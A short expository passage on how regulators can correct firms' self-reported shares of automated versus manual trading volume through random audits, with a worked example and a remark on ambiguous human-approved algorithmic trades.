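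Labels that firms assign themselves will contain mistakes, but regulators can estimate their effect by checking a random sample. Suppose firms label 70% of volume as automated. Auditors find that 5% of the volume labelled automated was really manual, and that 20% of the volume labelled manual was really automated. The corrected share is

$$0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.20=72.5\%$$

This only works if the auditors can agree on the right label. They may disagree about a trade that an algorithm proposed and a person approved in two seconds. Regulators could publish such trades as a separate category, as the CFTC did for futures trades with an automated order on only one side.
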